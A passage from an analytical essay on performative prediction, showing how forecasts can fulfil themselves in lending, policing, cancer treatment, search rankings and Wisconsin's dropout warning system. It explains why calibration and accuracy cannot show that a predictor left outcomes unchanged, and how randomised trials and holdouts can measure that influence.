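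Mäki is right about the word, and the distinction is useful for credit scoring. Suppose a lender defines anyone with a predicted risk above 0.3 as a high-risk customer. A published figure of 0.5 then makes the borrowers high-risk customers by definition. It does not make them default, although the higher repayments cause some of them to. A developer who says that the model discovered a group of high-risk customers has mistaken the lender's classification for a fact about the borrowers.

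The comparison with bridges is weaker. Building a bridge doesn't change the laws of mechanics, but traders who used the option formula probably changed the prices it was supposed to describe. The sociologists' central claim holds up as a claim about causes if they limit it to particular theories and users.

If everything is performative, the developer, the lender, the regulator and the borrower all help to make the default rate, and each can shift responsibility to the others. Law and Urry offer no way to tell large contributions from small ones. Effective performativity does, at least in principle, because it involves comparing what happened with what would have happened without the theory. Measures such as performative power are meant to quantify this difference for predictors. Mäki insists that people do the shaping, which directs attention to whoever built the model, bought it or set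 the cut-off.

Britain's auction of third-generation mobile phone licences shows that such people can be easy to find. The government hired the game theorist Ken Binmore to devise the rules and set three objectives, which were to bring in a new competitor, raise as much money as possible and leave the winners an adequate return. The auction raised £22 billion, against an original estimate of £5 billion, and the bidders complained that they had overpaid. Although game theory shaped the rules, the government had clearly chosen the aims.

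### Systems that learn from the people they sort

Machine-learning systems often affect people more directly than the option formula did, because software can act on a prediction before anybody has read it. Fourcade and Johns (2020), in *Loops, ladders and links*, describe how people and these systems shape one another on social media. The systems need a constant supply of behaviour to learn from, so engineers design platforms to draw out more of it. Users learn to watch how the platform responds to them and present themselves accordingly. The systems then use data on this adjusted behaviour to rank and group people again.

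Fourcade and Johns argue from examples and do not measure the size of these effects. If they are right, the standard mathematics cannot fully describe the effects. It uses a distribution map, which gives the same distribution of data whenever a developer deploys the same model. But people who have come to understand themselves differently may not go back to their old behaviour when the developer restores an old model.

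In *Machine Demons*, Pardo-Guerra (2026) adds that social categories are unstable because people may change in response to being classified, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called a looping effect. Physicists, by contrast, can discuss an object's mass without altering it. Developers also make judgements before training begins. They decide what problem the system should solve, which data to collect and how to label the correct answers, and then they score the system against those labels. For example, a lender has to decide whether a borrower who is sixty days late has defaulted. That decision doesn't change anyone's behaviour by itself, but every later measurement of accuracy depends on it.

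Pardo-Guerra also warns against treating a statistical regularity as a causal force. A model that predicts imprisonment rates from neighbourhood characteristics describes past correlations, but its users then talk as though it had found what causes imprisonment. Readers could easily make the same mistake with a default rate of 0.5 among borrowers charged the high interest rate.

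## Why accurate predictions do not show that the predictor stood aside

In the lending case, a record of accurate predictions does not support a developer's defence that the model only described the borrowers correctly and so nobody deserves blame. The record would support that defence only if it were less likely when predictions influence outcomes, and here it is just as likely either way. If the published risk is 0.5 and half of the borrowers default, the prediction is accurate whether they would have defaulted at any interest rate or most of them defaulted because the prediction led to a high rate.

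### Errors without an error signal

The philosophers King and Mertens attribute the appeal of such records to a "process mistake", which is treating something as independent of one's own project although the project affects it. For example, a lender might treat credit risk as a fixed trait of each borrower, when it depends partly on the rate the lender charges.

King and Mertens illustrate the consequences with a story about police captains in one city. A software bug has made the daily forecasts of crime hotspots essentially random, but nobody has noticed, and the captains all trust them. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots. Another keeps patrols at their usual strength and uses the forecasts only to divide difficult shifts fairly. A third sends officers away from the hotspots to reduce stress.

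Suppose that in any area officers would record 10 crimes a month with normal patrols, 15 with extra officers and 5 with fewer. The first captain, who sends extra officers to hotspots, records 15 crimes in a typical hotspot and 10 elsewhere, so the forecasts seem to work. The captain who shares out shifts evenly records 10 everywhere, and the one who avoids hotspots records only 5 in them. These two captains have what King and Mertens call an error signal, a mismatch that prompts them to look for a fault. The first captain has none, although the forecasts are equally worthless in all three precincts.

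The extra officers may have changed only how much crime was recorded, not how much took place. King and Mertens distinguish these two kinds of influence with a school example. A teacher who expects a student to do well might set harder exercises, so that the student learns more, or might mark the same work more generously. Either way, the student gets the high mark the teacher predicted. A developer who checks predictions against official records should ask whether the predictions affected the record-keeping as well as the people.

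The mistake can also repeat itself. After a month of apparent success, the first captain is likely to trust the forecasts more and send even more officers. If the data scientists then train their model on that precinct's records, future forecasts will be based partly on a pattern that began as a software bug.

King and Mertens imagine asking the people involved to justify an outcome of this kind. The predictor says that she was only predicting, and that influencing things is not part of that job. The user says that she acted because she expected the outcome, not to bring it about. Both may be sincere, because each thinks of her own work in a way that leaves out the influence, so neither would think to look for it. Companies can make this oversight more likely by keeping the two jobs apart. King and Mertens cite a *Harvard Business Review* article that recommends separating statisticians and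 software developers from the managers who use their results.

Knowing about the influence does not always help predictors find out whether they were right. In another of their examples, doctors use neurological tests to predict that a patient in a coma will have a poor outcome. They withdraw life support because they believe this is in the patient's interests, and the patient dies. Nobody has made a process mistake, since everyone understood what would follow from the prediction. But if the test was wrong about this patient, no one will find out. Even a hundred such deaths would not justify more confidence in the test, because the patients would have died after life support was withdrawn whether or not the test was right.

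### Why calibrated predictions are always available

Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that even very demanding tests of a predictor's accuracy cannot show that it stood aside. A developer could object that the captain's check was crude and that a serious audit would test the predictions in far more detail, but the proof covers such audits too.

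The basic test is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the cases given a probability of 30%, the event happens 30% of the time, and likewise for every other figure. This is a fairly weak requirement, since a forecaster who gives every borrower the average default rate will meet it. Multicalibration is stricter because the figures must also be right within each of a list of groups, such as renters or borrowers under 30. Let *x* be a person's features, *p* the prediction and *y* the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Perdomo's general condition is

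$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[c(x,p)\,(y-p)\right]\,\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every test } c \text{ in } C$$

Each test *c* gives weights to cases. For example, a test might count only renters who received a prediction of 0.3, and the condition then limits the average error among those renters. *C* is the auditor's list of tests, and ε is the error the auditor will tolerate. The average is taken over the data that deploying the predictor produces.

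If a predictor meets this condition for a rich list of tests, an auditor using those tests cannot distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the predictor's probabilities. Perdomo observes that we might then "seemingly believe that *f* is not influencing the data at all", where *f* is the predictor. Perdomo rejects this inference, which is the developer's defence.

Accuracy does not show that a predictor stood aside, partly because suitable training can produce an accurate predictor however the world reacts to its predictions. The proof begins with a game in which a forecaster announces a probability and an opponent then picks the outcome that increases the forecaster's error most. This opponent can do anything that a population reacting to predictions can do, so a method that keeps its errors small against the opponent will also keep them small in the world.

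One such method, K29, uses its past errors to choose each forecast. For each figure it might announce, it adds up the differences between past outcomes and past forecasts, giving more weight to cases with similar features and forecasts close to that figure. It then announces a figure for which this sum is zero. If there is none, it announces 0 or 1, whichever ensures that the next error cannot add to the existing imbalance. For example, if past forecasts have been too low on balance whatever figure it considers, it announces 1, so the next forecast cannot be too low.

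Because a new error never points in the same direction as the old ones, the square of the accumulated imbalance grows by at most a fixed amount each round. After *n* rounds, the imbalance is at most proportional to √*n*, so the average error per round is at most proportional to 1/√*n*. To turn the method into a single predictor, Perdomo picks one of the *n* forecasting rules at random for each prediction.

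This randomness lets the result cover cases that the older theorem of Grunberg and Modigliani could not. In the Covid example, where no single forecast can be right, a forecaster could choose at random between 0.5, which does not lead people to distance, and a figure just above it, which does. Infections would then be high about half the time, and forecasts of roughly one half would be correct on average.

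The theorem assumes that predictions affect outcomes but not the features of the people in the data, and K29 needs tests whose weights vary smoothly with the forecast. Some other guarantees of accuracy are much harder to obtain. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies predictions that are sets of possible outcomes, which should contain the true outcome in, say, 90% of cases once retraining has settled. Let *L* be a limit on how far the data distribution can shift when the model changes by one unit. If *L* is 1 or more, no method can guarantee such coverage in every possible world without sometimes giving the useless set that contains every outcome. If *L* is below 1, the developer needs about 1/(1 − *L*)² times as much data as usual, which is a hundred times as much when *L* is 0.9. Even then, the guarantee covers only the population that the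 settled model has produced.

Perdomo also showed that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a suitably multicalibrated predictor is performatively stable. If the outcomes look as though they came from the predictor's own probabilities, no alternative on the auditor's list can have a lower average error on them. Farina and Perdomo later extended the result, showing that a broad class of ordinary online learning methods reaches stability however abruptly the world reacts to predictions. Because training can reach stability even when predictions strongly influence outcomes, stability is no evidence that the influence is weak.

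The same reasoning applies to a safeguard in the design by Bengio and colleagues. They require that a published prediction remain the system's prediction after the system accounts for the effect of publishing it. In the lending case, both 0.1 and 0.5 would pass.

### A calibrated predictor with the highest risk

Perdomo's second reason for rejecting the defence is an example in which a predictor passes all these tests and still performs about as badly as possible. There are no features, so the predictor gives everybody the same kind of forecast. If it publishes *p*, the chance of the event becomes

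$$g(p) = \begin{cases} p + 0.01 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ p - 0.01 & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The event's probability depends on the forecast but always differs from it by one percentage point, so no single forecast can be exactly right. The predictor can instead choose at random, with equal probability, between 0.5 and a very slightly higher figure. After a forecast of 0.5 the event happens 51% of the time, and after the higher forecast it happens about 49% of the time. A test that varies smoothly with the forecast gives nearly the same weight to both figures, so the two errors almost cancel. By moving the figures closer together, the predictor can make its error on any such test as small as an auditor requires.

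Scoring the forecasts by squared error gives the following results.

| Published prediction | Chance of the event | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.2501 |
| 0.5 or just above, at random | about 0.50 | about 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Perdomo describes the calibrated predictor's risk as the maximum. This is correct to within 0.0001, since a constant prediction of 0.49 is slightly worse. The predictor also explains none of the variation in outcomes. An event that happens half the time has a variance of 0.25, which is also the predictor's average squared error, so the predictor does no better than someone who knows only the overall rate.

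A predictor that always publishes 0 has lower error than the calibrated predictor only because it steers the outcome. Neither explains any of the variation, so the lower error doesn't show that the calibrated predictor missed something. If the event is a default, publishing 0 leads to 10 defaults per thousand borrowers and publishing 1 leads to 990, with the same error. The calibrated predictor would lead to about 500 while passing every test on the auditor's list.

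### Medical models that stay accurate while patients do worse

Hospitals face a practical version of this problem when doctors use a model's predictions of patients' outcomes to help decide whom to treat. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) studied such models in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Researchers often judge these models by discrimination, the ability to assign higher predicted risks to patients who go on to have the outcome than to those who don't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

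Their main example concerns radiotherapy that relieves symptoms in patients with end-stage cancer. A medical centre has been treating everyone, but the therapy has side effects and experts advise giving less of it, so the centre decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy. These patients now die sooner still, while the others go on receiving a treatment that does little for them. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, so the model's discrimination improves.

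The example is hypothetical and has no survival figures, but van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated a wide range of treatments and patients. In one of their simulations, half of the patients have a good prognosis and half a poor one, and treatment multiplies the odds of a good outcome by 2.5 in both groups. When everyone is treated, 79% of the good-prognosis patients and 60% of the poor-prognosis patients do well, and the model's AUC is 0.61. When doctors treat only the good-prognosis patients, the share of poor-prognosis patients who do well falls to 38%, and the AUC rises to 0.71. About 110 fewer patients in every 1,000 do well, but a hospital that monitored only discrimination, which AUC measures, would record an improvement.

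Discrimination can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose nobody has been receiving a drug that prevents heart attacks, and doctors begin giving it to the patients at highest predicted risk. Their risk moves closer to everyone else's, so the AUC falls. The hospital might then withdraw a model that was helping to prevent heart attacks. Interpreting a change in AUC requires knowing which patients the model directs treatment to and how doctors treated patients before.

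| Patients treated under the model | Earlier practice | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high predicted risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high predicted risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

These verdicts follow from a deliberately simple setting with two kinds of patient, the same earlier treatment for all of them, and no change in who comes to the hospital. Van Amsterdam and colleagues present the table as a way to work out afterwards whether a model that doctors adopted without a proper trial may have done harm, and do not recommend it for approving new models. The pattern of care does occur in practice, since doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score,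 specifically to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly.

A calibration check would have revealed the harm in the simulated hospital, because the model gave poor-prognosis patients a 60% chance of doing well and only 38% did after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if a model is calibrated both on the records from before deployment and on those from after it, then using the model did not change outcomes. If the model's prediction for each group matches the group's rate of good outcomes both before and after deployment, that rate has not changed. Either doctors treat the group as before, or the treatment has no effect on it.

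This is consistent with Perdomo's example of a calibrated predictor that has a large influence. Perdomo checks predictions only against the data that the predictor itself produces, while van Amsterdam and colleagues also use records from before anyone acted on the model. Those older records serve as a comparison group, which a developer can lose just by retraining. Suppose the hospital refits its model to the new records. The model now correctly gives poor-prognosis patients a 38% chance of doing well. If doctors treat anyone above 70%, their decisions stay the same and so do the outcomes. The model is stable and perfectly calibrated on its own data, but the same patients still miss a treatment that would help them.

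Retraining is a common remedy when a deployed model's accuracy slips. Van Amsterdam and colleagues add that AI guidance from US and European medicines regulators recommends monitoring models after deployment but focuses on predictive performance. A hospital that followed this guidance and retrained promptly could erase its own evidence of harm.

### What would reveal the influence

To detect a prediction's influence, one has to know what happens to similar people when the prediction is different or absent. Ordinary records rarely show this. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that data collected under a fixed model cannot in general be used to separate a prediction's effect from the effects of the features it is based on. If everyone with a given income and payment history received a predicted risk of 0.5, no record shows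 how such a person would have fared with a predicted risk of 0.1.

They also found conditions under which the effect can be recovered. One is that the model adds some randomness to its predictions, so that similar people sometimes receive different ones. Another is that it gives only a few possible predictions. If a lender rounds risks to the nearest tenth, applicants at 0.449 and 0.451 are almost identical but receive 0.4 and 0.5. A jump in the default rate between applicants just below the cutoff and those just above it would suggest that the score itself had an effect. Either approach requires records that match predictions to outcomes, which many organisations do not keep.

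A randomised trial gives a more direct answer. The lender could choose 100 of the 1,000 borrowers at random and charge them the low rate. About 10 of them would default, give or take about three, compared with about 450 of the remaining 900. Even this small trial would show that the borrowers' risk of default was not fixed at the published figure of 0.5.

*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* proposes that hospitals withhold risk scores from doctors for a randomly chosen group of patients, so that developers can retrain the model on outcomes it did not affect.

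This 2022 paper is mainly about how many patients should go without the score so that their data can train the next model. Those patients lose whatever benefit the score brings, but if the group is too small, the next model is poorly trained and everyone else is worse off. The paper recommends erring on the large side, because the harm can grow faster when the group is too small than when it is too big.

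Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard a cluster randomised trial as the best test. Researchers give randomly chosen caregivers access to the model, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is cheaper but less reliable, because other policies may have changed at the same time or outcomes may already have been improving. Continuous monitoring has the same problems. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) found only one earlier work on how to monitor a model whose predictions affect the outcomes.

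Some predictions leave no usable comparison group. If a newspaper showed its forecast of a bank run to only half of the depositors, they would tell the others, and a run by either half could make the bank fail. Outcomes may also take too long to observe. A lender that issues ten-year loans will have replaced its model several times before a trial of the first version is complete.

In other cases a comparison is possible but hard to justify. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes creating holdout data on hospital readmissions by withholding a treatment the model recommends from some patients. Doctors may refuse to do this if they have good reason to think the treatment works. To learn how often the coma prognosis is wrong, doctors would have to keep some patients on life support after a poor prognosis, against what they judge to be those patients' interests. If they withdraw life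 support instead, the deaths that follow are not evidence that the prognosis was right.

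## How much predictions change outcomes

A developer who says a predictor has no effect on outcomes is making a factual claim, and for some predictors it is nearly true. Researchers can test the claim by comparing what people do under different predictions, but not by measuring the predictor's accuracy. They have found that predictions have a large effect on which search results people click, while an early-warning system in Wisconsin's schools may have had no effect.

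### Performative power

Hardt and colleagues defined performative power as the largest average change that a firm could cause in people's data by changing its predictor. Let *U* be the people concerned and *F* the set of predictors the firm could deploy. For each person *u*, let *z*(*u*) be their data under the current predictor and *z<sub>f</sub>*(*u*) the data they would produce under another predictor *f*. Then

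$$P = \sup_{f \in F}\ \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{dist}\big(z(u),\, z_f(u)\big)\right]$$

Here "dist" measures how far apart two data points are, and "sup" selects the predictor with the largest effect. Suppose the developer in the lending case now publishes 0.1. Switching to 0.5 would raise the default rate from 10% to 50%. At least 40% of borrowers would have a different outcome, so the developer's performative power is at least 0.4. A weather forecaster's performative power over rain is zero.

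Investigators don't need to know the firm's aims or how its market works, and the effect of any one change of predictor gives them a lower bound on the firm's influence. They do have to choose which people and which outcomes to count, and the answer can depend heavily on that choice. The pollster's unlucky poll, for example, moved only half a percent of the vote but changed who won the election.

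Performative power also limits what a developer could gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues compare a predictor fitted to existing data with the one with the lowest performative risk. For a yes-or-no outcome scored by squared error, their result implies that the two predictors' average errors differ by at most 4*P*. If *P* is 0.004, steering can lower the error by at most 0.016, which gives the developer little reason to steer.

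### Alternatives and competition

People who have good alternatives don't need to adapt to a predictor. Hardt and colleagues model people who can change their features, at a cost, to get a favourable classification. Let γ be what that classification is worth to them and β what they could get elsewhere. They will spend at most the difference, which gives the bound

$$P \le 2L\,\max(0,\ \gamma - \beta)$$

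where *L* converts the cost of a change into its size. Suppose a platform's recommendation is worth $100 to a video creator who could earn $80 by posting elsewhere. The creator will spend at most $20 on changing the videos to suit the platform's predictor. If the alternative were also worth $100, the platform would have no power over the videos. The factor of 2 allows for the creator's current videos and those made for a new predictor each lying $20 of changes from the originals, in opposite directions.

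Competition can have the same effect. In a simple version of the model, two firms offer interchangeable services and people choose whichever sets the easier standard. At equilibrium, neither firm has any performative power. If one raises its standard, people go to the other and face the old standard, and neither can lower its standard without losing money. A defendant whose bail depends on a risk score can't switch to a different provider in this way.

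But firms with little individual power can still have a large effect together. Hardt and colleagues show that as the number of equal-sized firms grows, their predictions approach a stable model for the whole market. Suppose a hundred equal-sized lenders all predict 0.5, charge the high rate and check their predictions against the market's pooled repayment records. A lender that switched to 0.1 would change the interest rate for only 1% of borrowers, and its average error would rise from 0.25 to about 0.41. If one lender served the whole market, the same switch would reduce its error to 0.09.

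Each of the hundred lenders has a performative power of 0.004 and can truthfully say that it hardly affects the market's default rate. Half of the borrowers still default, because all the lenders charge the high rate. If the lenders all switched together, they would regain the power of a monopoly. A developer who sold the same score to all of them would already have that power.

### Rearranged search results

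In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. A central question in the case was how much a search engine can redirect people by rearranging its results page. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this without Google's cooperation in *An engine not a camera*.

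They recruited 85 volunteers, who installed a Chrome extension. Whenever a volunteer searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page, picked an arrangement at random and displayed it. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay to notice. The extension left some pages unchanged for comparison. On others it swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements and shopping boxes, or did both. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it recorded 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks from each volunteer's first four days, in case knowing about the study affected their behaviour, and clicks on pages the extension could not reliably rearrange. That left 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

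Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut its share by 27 percentage points. Since only the order had changed, Google's performative power over these clicks is at least 0.27.

Advertisements and shopping boxes added to the effect. The extension could hide them but not insert them, so the researchers compared pages that showed them with pages where the extension had hidden them. The following figures are for searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3% of the total.

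| Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the top result loses |
|---|---|
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added | 44% |
| Moved down one place, shopping box added | 53% |
| Moved down one place, advertisements and shopping box added | 66% |

How much traffic a website could lose also depends on how else people reach it. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt imagine a shopping site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, mostly when it ranks first or second. They estimate that Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic. By the same arithmetic, if only 20% of referrals came from Google, it could redirect about 7%.

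Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks, so every order it tried was close to performatively stable. If a search engine ranked results by clicks, its own data would largely confirm whichever of these orders it used. Google's usual top result drew more clicks in first place than other results did in that position, so Google's order was not arbitrary. But no one can tell from clicks recorded under a single order how many came from relevance and how many from position.

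The researchers recruited the volunteers personally, and only about 600 searches were on Bing, so the exact figures may not hold for other users. However, the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain when a result moved down two places.

### Telling people their scores

People can also change their behaviour when they learn their score. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested this in an experiment with five treatments. Before making a choice that affected another person, a decision maker could see a score predicting how that person would behave. Afterwards, the scored person learned the score and that the decision maker had been able to use it. Although the algorithmic scores were badly wrong, people who learned theirs shifted their behaviour towards what the score predicted.

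Bauer and Gill offer two explanations, which they illustrate with a manager who hires someone despite a prediction of poor performance. When the new employee learns of the prediction, it may become an anchor, a starting point for judging what standard of work is normal. The employee may also reason that the manager expected little and hired them anyway, which makes it easier to justify doing less. Psychologists call this excuse "moral wiggle room". The excuse depends on the manager having known about the prediction, whereas anchoring does not.

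When the decision maker had gone against the score, algorithmic scores were self-fulfilling but scores from human experts were not. Bauer and Gill attribute the difference to people's beliefs about why someone would overrule an algorithm rather than an expert.

Regulators increasingly require organisations to tell people their scores so that people can challenge mistakes. The experiment suggests that simply telling someone a mistaken score can make it more accurate. It does not show how large the effect would be for loans, where repayment depends on having the money as well as on intentions. But a developer cannot assume that a score has no effect just because the deployer ignored it.

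### A school warning system that may have changed little

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System was meant to prevent the outcomes it predicted. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state's education department ran it from 2012 to 2023, using more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to predict their chance of graduating from high school on time. The system labelled each student's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high. If schools gave effective help to the students labelled high-risk, more of them would graduate than the system had predicted.

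*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied about 215,000 students whom the system had scored in eighth grade. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of the high-risk students. The scores understated students' chances of graduating but ranked the students well, with an AUC of 0.80.

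To find out whether the labels changed anything, the researchers compared students on either side of each cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. A student received the high-risk label if their predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 0.03, was below 0.785. As with the rounded credit scores, a jump in the graduation rate at that cut-off would show the label's effect. The main estimates cover only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

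| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect, but the high-risk label may also have raised graduation by more than 11 points. The 75% confidence interval for that label's effect, a weaker standard of evidence, excludes zero and runs from 0.8 to 8.7 points. A separate test of whether the scores had any effect beyond the labels was also inconclusive.

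Farina and Perdomo nevertheless cite the Wisconsin research as showing empirically that the likelihood of graduating has a "discontinuous jump" at the cut-off, but the 2023 estimates don't establish one. Farina and Perdomo also print an inequality that, read literally, gives students above the cut-off a much lower graduation rate than those below it, the reverse of what the study found. Their theorem doesn't depend on the example, but the Wisconsin data are weak evidence that small changes in a prediction cause large changes in outcomes.

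Schools did not have to act on the labels, which may help explain a small effect. The department recommended that they attend to high-risk students first, but only about two thirds of districts logged on regularly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received.

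The system may also have been accurate mainly because of conditions that a label could not change. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues built one model that used only facts about schools and districts, and another that also used facts about individual students. The first identified at-risk students nearly as well as the second. Of the 11% of students that each model ranked least likely to graduate, 68% graduated in the first model's group and 61% in the second's.

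If the labels had no effect, the department could truthfully say it had only predicted who would drop out, but its programme would have failed. If the labels did help, errors in the scores affected who received that help. Among students whose actual graduation rate was about 80%, White students scored around 0.35 and non-White students closer to 0.6. Schools that followed the ranking would have helped the White students first, although both groups were equally at risk.

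### Effects that the data cannot reveal

The Wisconsin researchers could at least use the cut-offs. Without something of that kind, records collected under a fixed model generally cannot isolate a prediction's effect, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved. To see why, suppose a person with features *x* receives the prediction *f*(*x*), and their average outcome is

$$y = g(x) + \alpha f(x)$$

where *g*(*x*) is a baseline and α is the strength of the prediction's effect. The records show only the total. Because everyone with the same features gets the same prediction, a different α can fit the records equally well if *g* changes to compensate.

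For example, if half of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 0.5 default, their baseline might be 0.5 and the prediction might have no effect, or their baseline might be 0.1 and α might be 0.8. Both explanations fit the records. If the developer published 0.1 instead, 50% would default under the first explanation and 18% under the second.

More records of the same kind would not help to choose between them, and neither would retraining a stable model.

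Random variation in predictions, rounding, and even an overcomplicated model can help measure how much predictions change outcomes. Suppose a model has picked up noise in its training data and predicts a much higher default risk for people earning $40,100 than for people earning $40,000. A matching jump in defaults must come from the prediction, but only if the default rate would otherwise change smoothly with income.

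Assigning predictions at random avoids the need for such assumptions, but small effects require very large trials. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculate how many people a trial needs. Let *a* and *b* be the rates at which an event happens under two predictions. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the minimum number of people for each prediction is about

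$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{2(a+b)-(a+b)^2}{2(a-b)^2}$$

Applied to borrowers, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Default rate under one prediction | Default rate under the other | Borrowers needed for each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | about 10 |
| 10% | 20% | about 100 |
| 10% | 11% | about 7,200 |
| 10% | 10.1% | about 690,000 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because a trial of the minimum size would detect the effect only about half the time. Roughly doubling the trial's size would raise the chance of detection to 80%.

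In any affordable trial, some effects are too small to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these cases "regions of indistinguishability". Their method also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in much the same way. If a high-risk label encouraged some students and discouraged as many others, the average effect could be zero even though the label had affected many students. A developer who reports finding no effect should therefore say how small an effect the trial could have detected, and for whom.

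### Concentrated influence and small forecasters

In *Performative Power in Science*, the philosopher van Basshuysen argues that influence on outcomes is not a problem in itself. If a private person predicts that a bank will fail, probably nothing happens. The same prediction from a well-known economic think tank could cause a run on the bank. Van Basshuysen traces the difference to how many people a prediction reaches, whether they accept it and how relevant it is to them.

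On this view, the danger is that one source, or a group of sources with uniform views, gains more influence than the quality of its work justifies. Breaking up that concentration could increase the total effect of predictions, for example by giving a better but neglected forecast a wider audience. Van Basshuysen would sometimes welcome that increase. Scientists would be responsible for the quality of what they publish and should try to foresee and avoid very harmful effects. Responsibility for how much influence their results have would be shared more widely across a democratic society.

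This account explains why the think tank has to be more careful than the private person, even if both use the same evidence. It is less helpful when any of several predictions would come true if published. A developer who publishes 0.5 in the lending case is exactly right, so it is hard to say that the figure has more influence than its quality justifies. Van Basshuysen deliberately leaves open what makes a prediction good when it can change its own target. More forecasters do not solve this if they all make the same prediction, as the hundred lenders do.

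A forecaster with little reach can often fairly claim to have no effect. Someone who predicts to a dozen readers that a bank will fail has almost no power over the bank, so the claim needs no further defence. It is weaker if a newspaper is likely to repeat the prediction, or if many small forecasters use the same model.

A forecaster that reaches few people can still have considerable power over them. A developer whose score sets the interest rate for 1% of a country's borrowers may have a performative power of 0.004 over the whole market but 0.4 over those borrowers. The developer can fairly claim to have almost no effect on the national default rate, but its score may still decide whether a borrower whom no other lender will accept can afford the loan.

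## What decides which stable outcome is reached

When a predictor strongly influences outcomes, any of several predictions may come true if published. Simon's fixed-point argument of 1954 guarantees only that, under suitable conditions, at least one such prediction exists. Grunberg and Modigliani made the same argument in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) about a market whose suppliers hear a price forecast and adjust their output.

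Suppose the price of a bushel of wheat will be $16 minus 0.6 times the price farmers expected when they planted, because farmers who expect a high price plant more. Farmers who hear no forecast expect $5, so the price will be $13. An economist who works this out and publishes $13 will be wrong, since farmers will plant more and the price will fall to $8.20. If she publishes $10 instead, the price will be $10.

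Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find that figure the economist must know the whole function *R*, which gives the outcome for each published prediction, and that *R* depends on how many people believe her. If half of the farmers ignore her and go on expecting $5, the only correct forecast is about $11.15. As Perdomo notes, the 1954 proofs give no method for finding a correct forecast. Whether one exists depends on the assumptions. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

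In the wheat market, *R* falls as the forecast rises, so its graph can cross the diagonal only once and there is only one correct forecast. Palacio-Vera calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy, and "trackers" if they do the same, like depositors in a bank run. Where trackers dominate, *R* rises with the forecast and may meet the diagonal several times, so there may be several correct forecasts. A forecaster whom everybody believes can then be right even if nobody could have said what would have happened without a forecast. The 1954 proofs don't show which correct forecast will come about.

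### The first estimate and the cut-off

In the lending case, the lender charges the high interest rate if the published risk is above 0.3. A first estimate of 0.25 leads to a default rate of 0.1, while one of 0.35 leads to a default rate of 0.5, or 400 more defaults per thousand borrowers. With samples of 40 borrowers, chance alone could easily make two estimates differ by 0.1. A developer whose records come from years of high interest rates will start with an estimate of 0.5 and stay there.

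The bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues has a similar tipping point, at 0.6. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each come true. If the newspaper starts at 0.5 and keeps retraining, its forecast falls to 0.476, then 0.446, and eventually approaches 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, the forecast rises to 0.718, then 0.738, and approaches 0.9. The newspaper would hardly ever end up at 0.6, because after even the slightest error, retraining moves the forecast further away.

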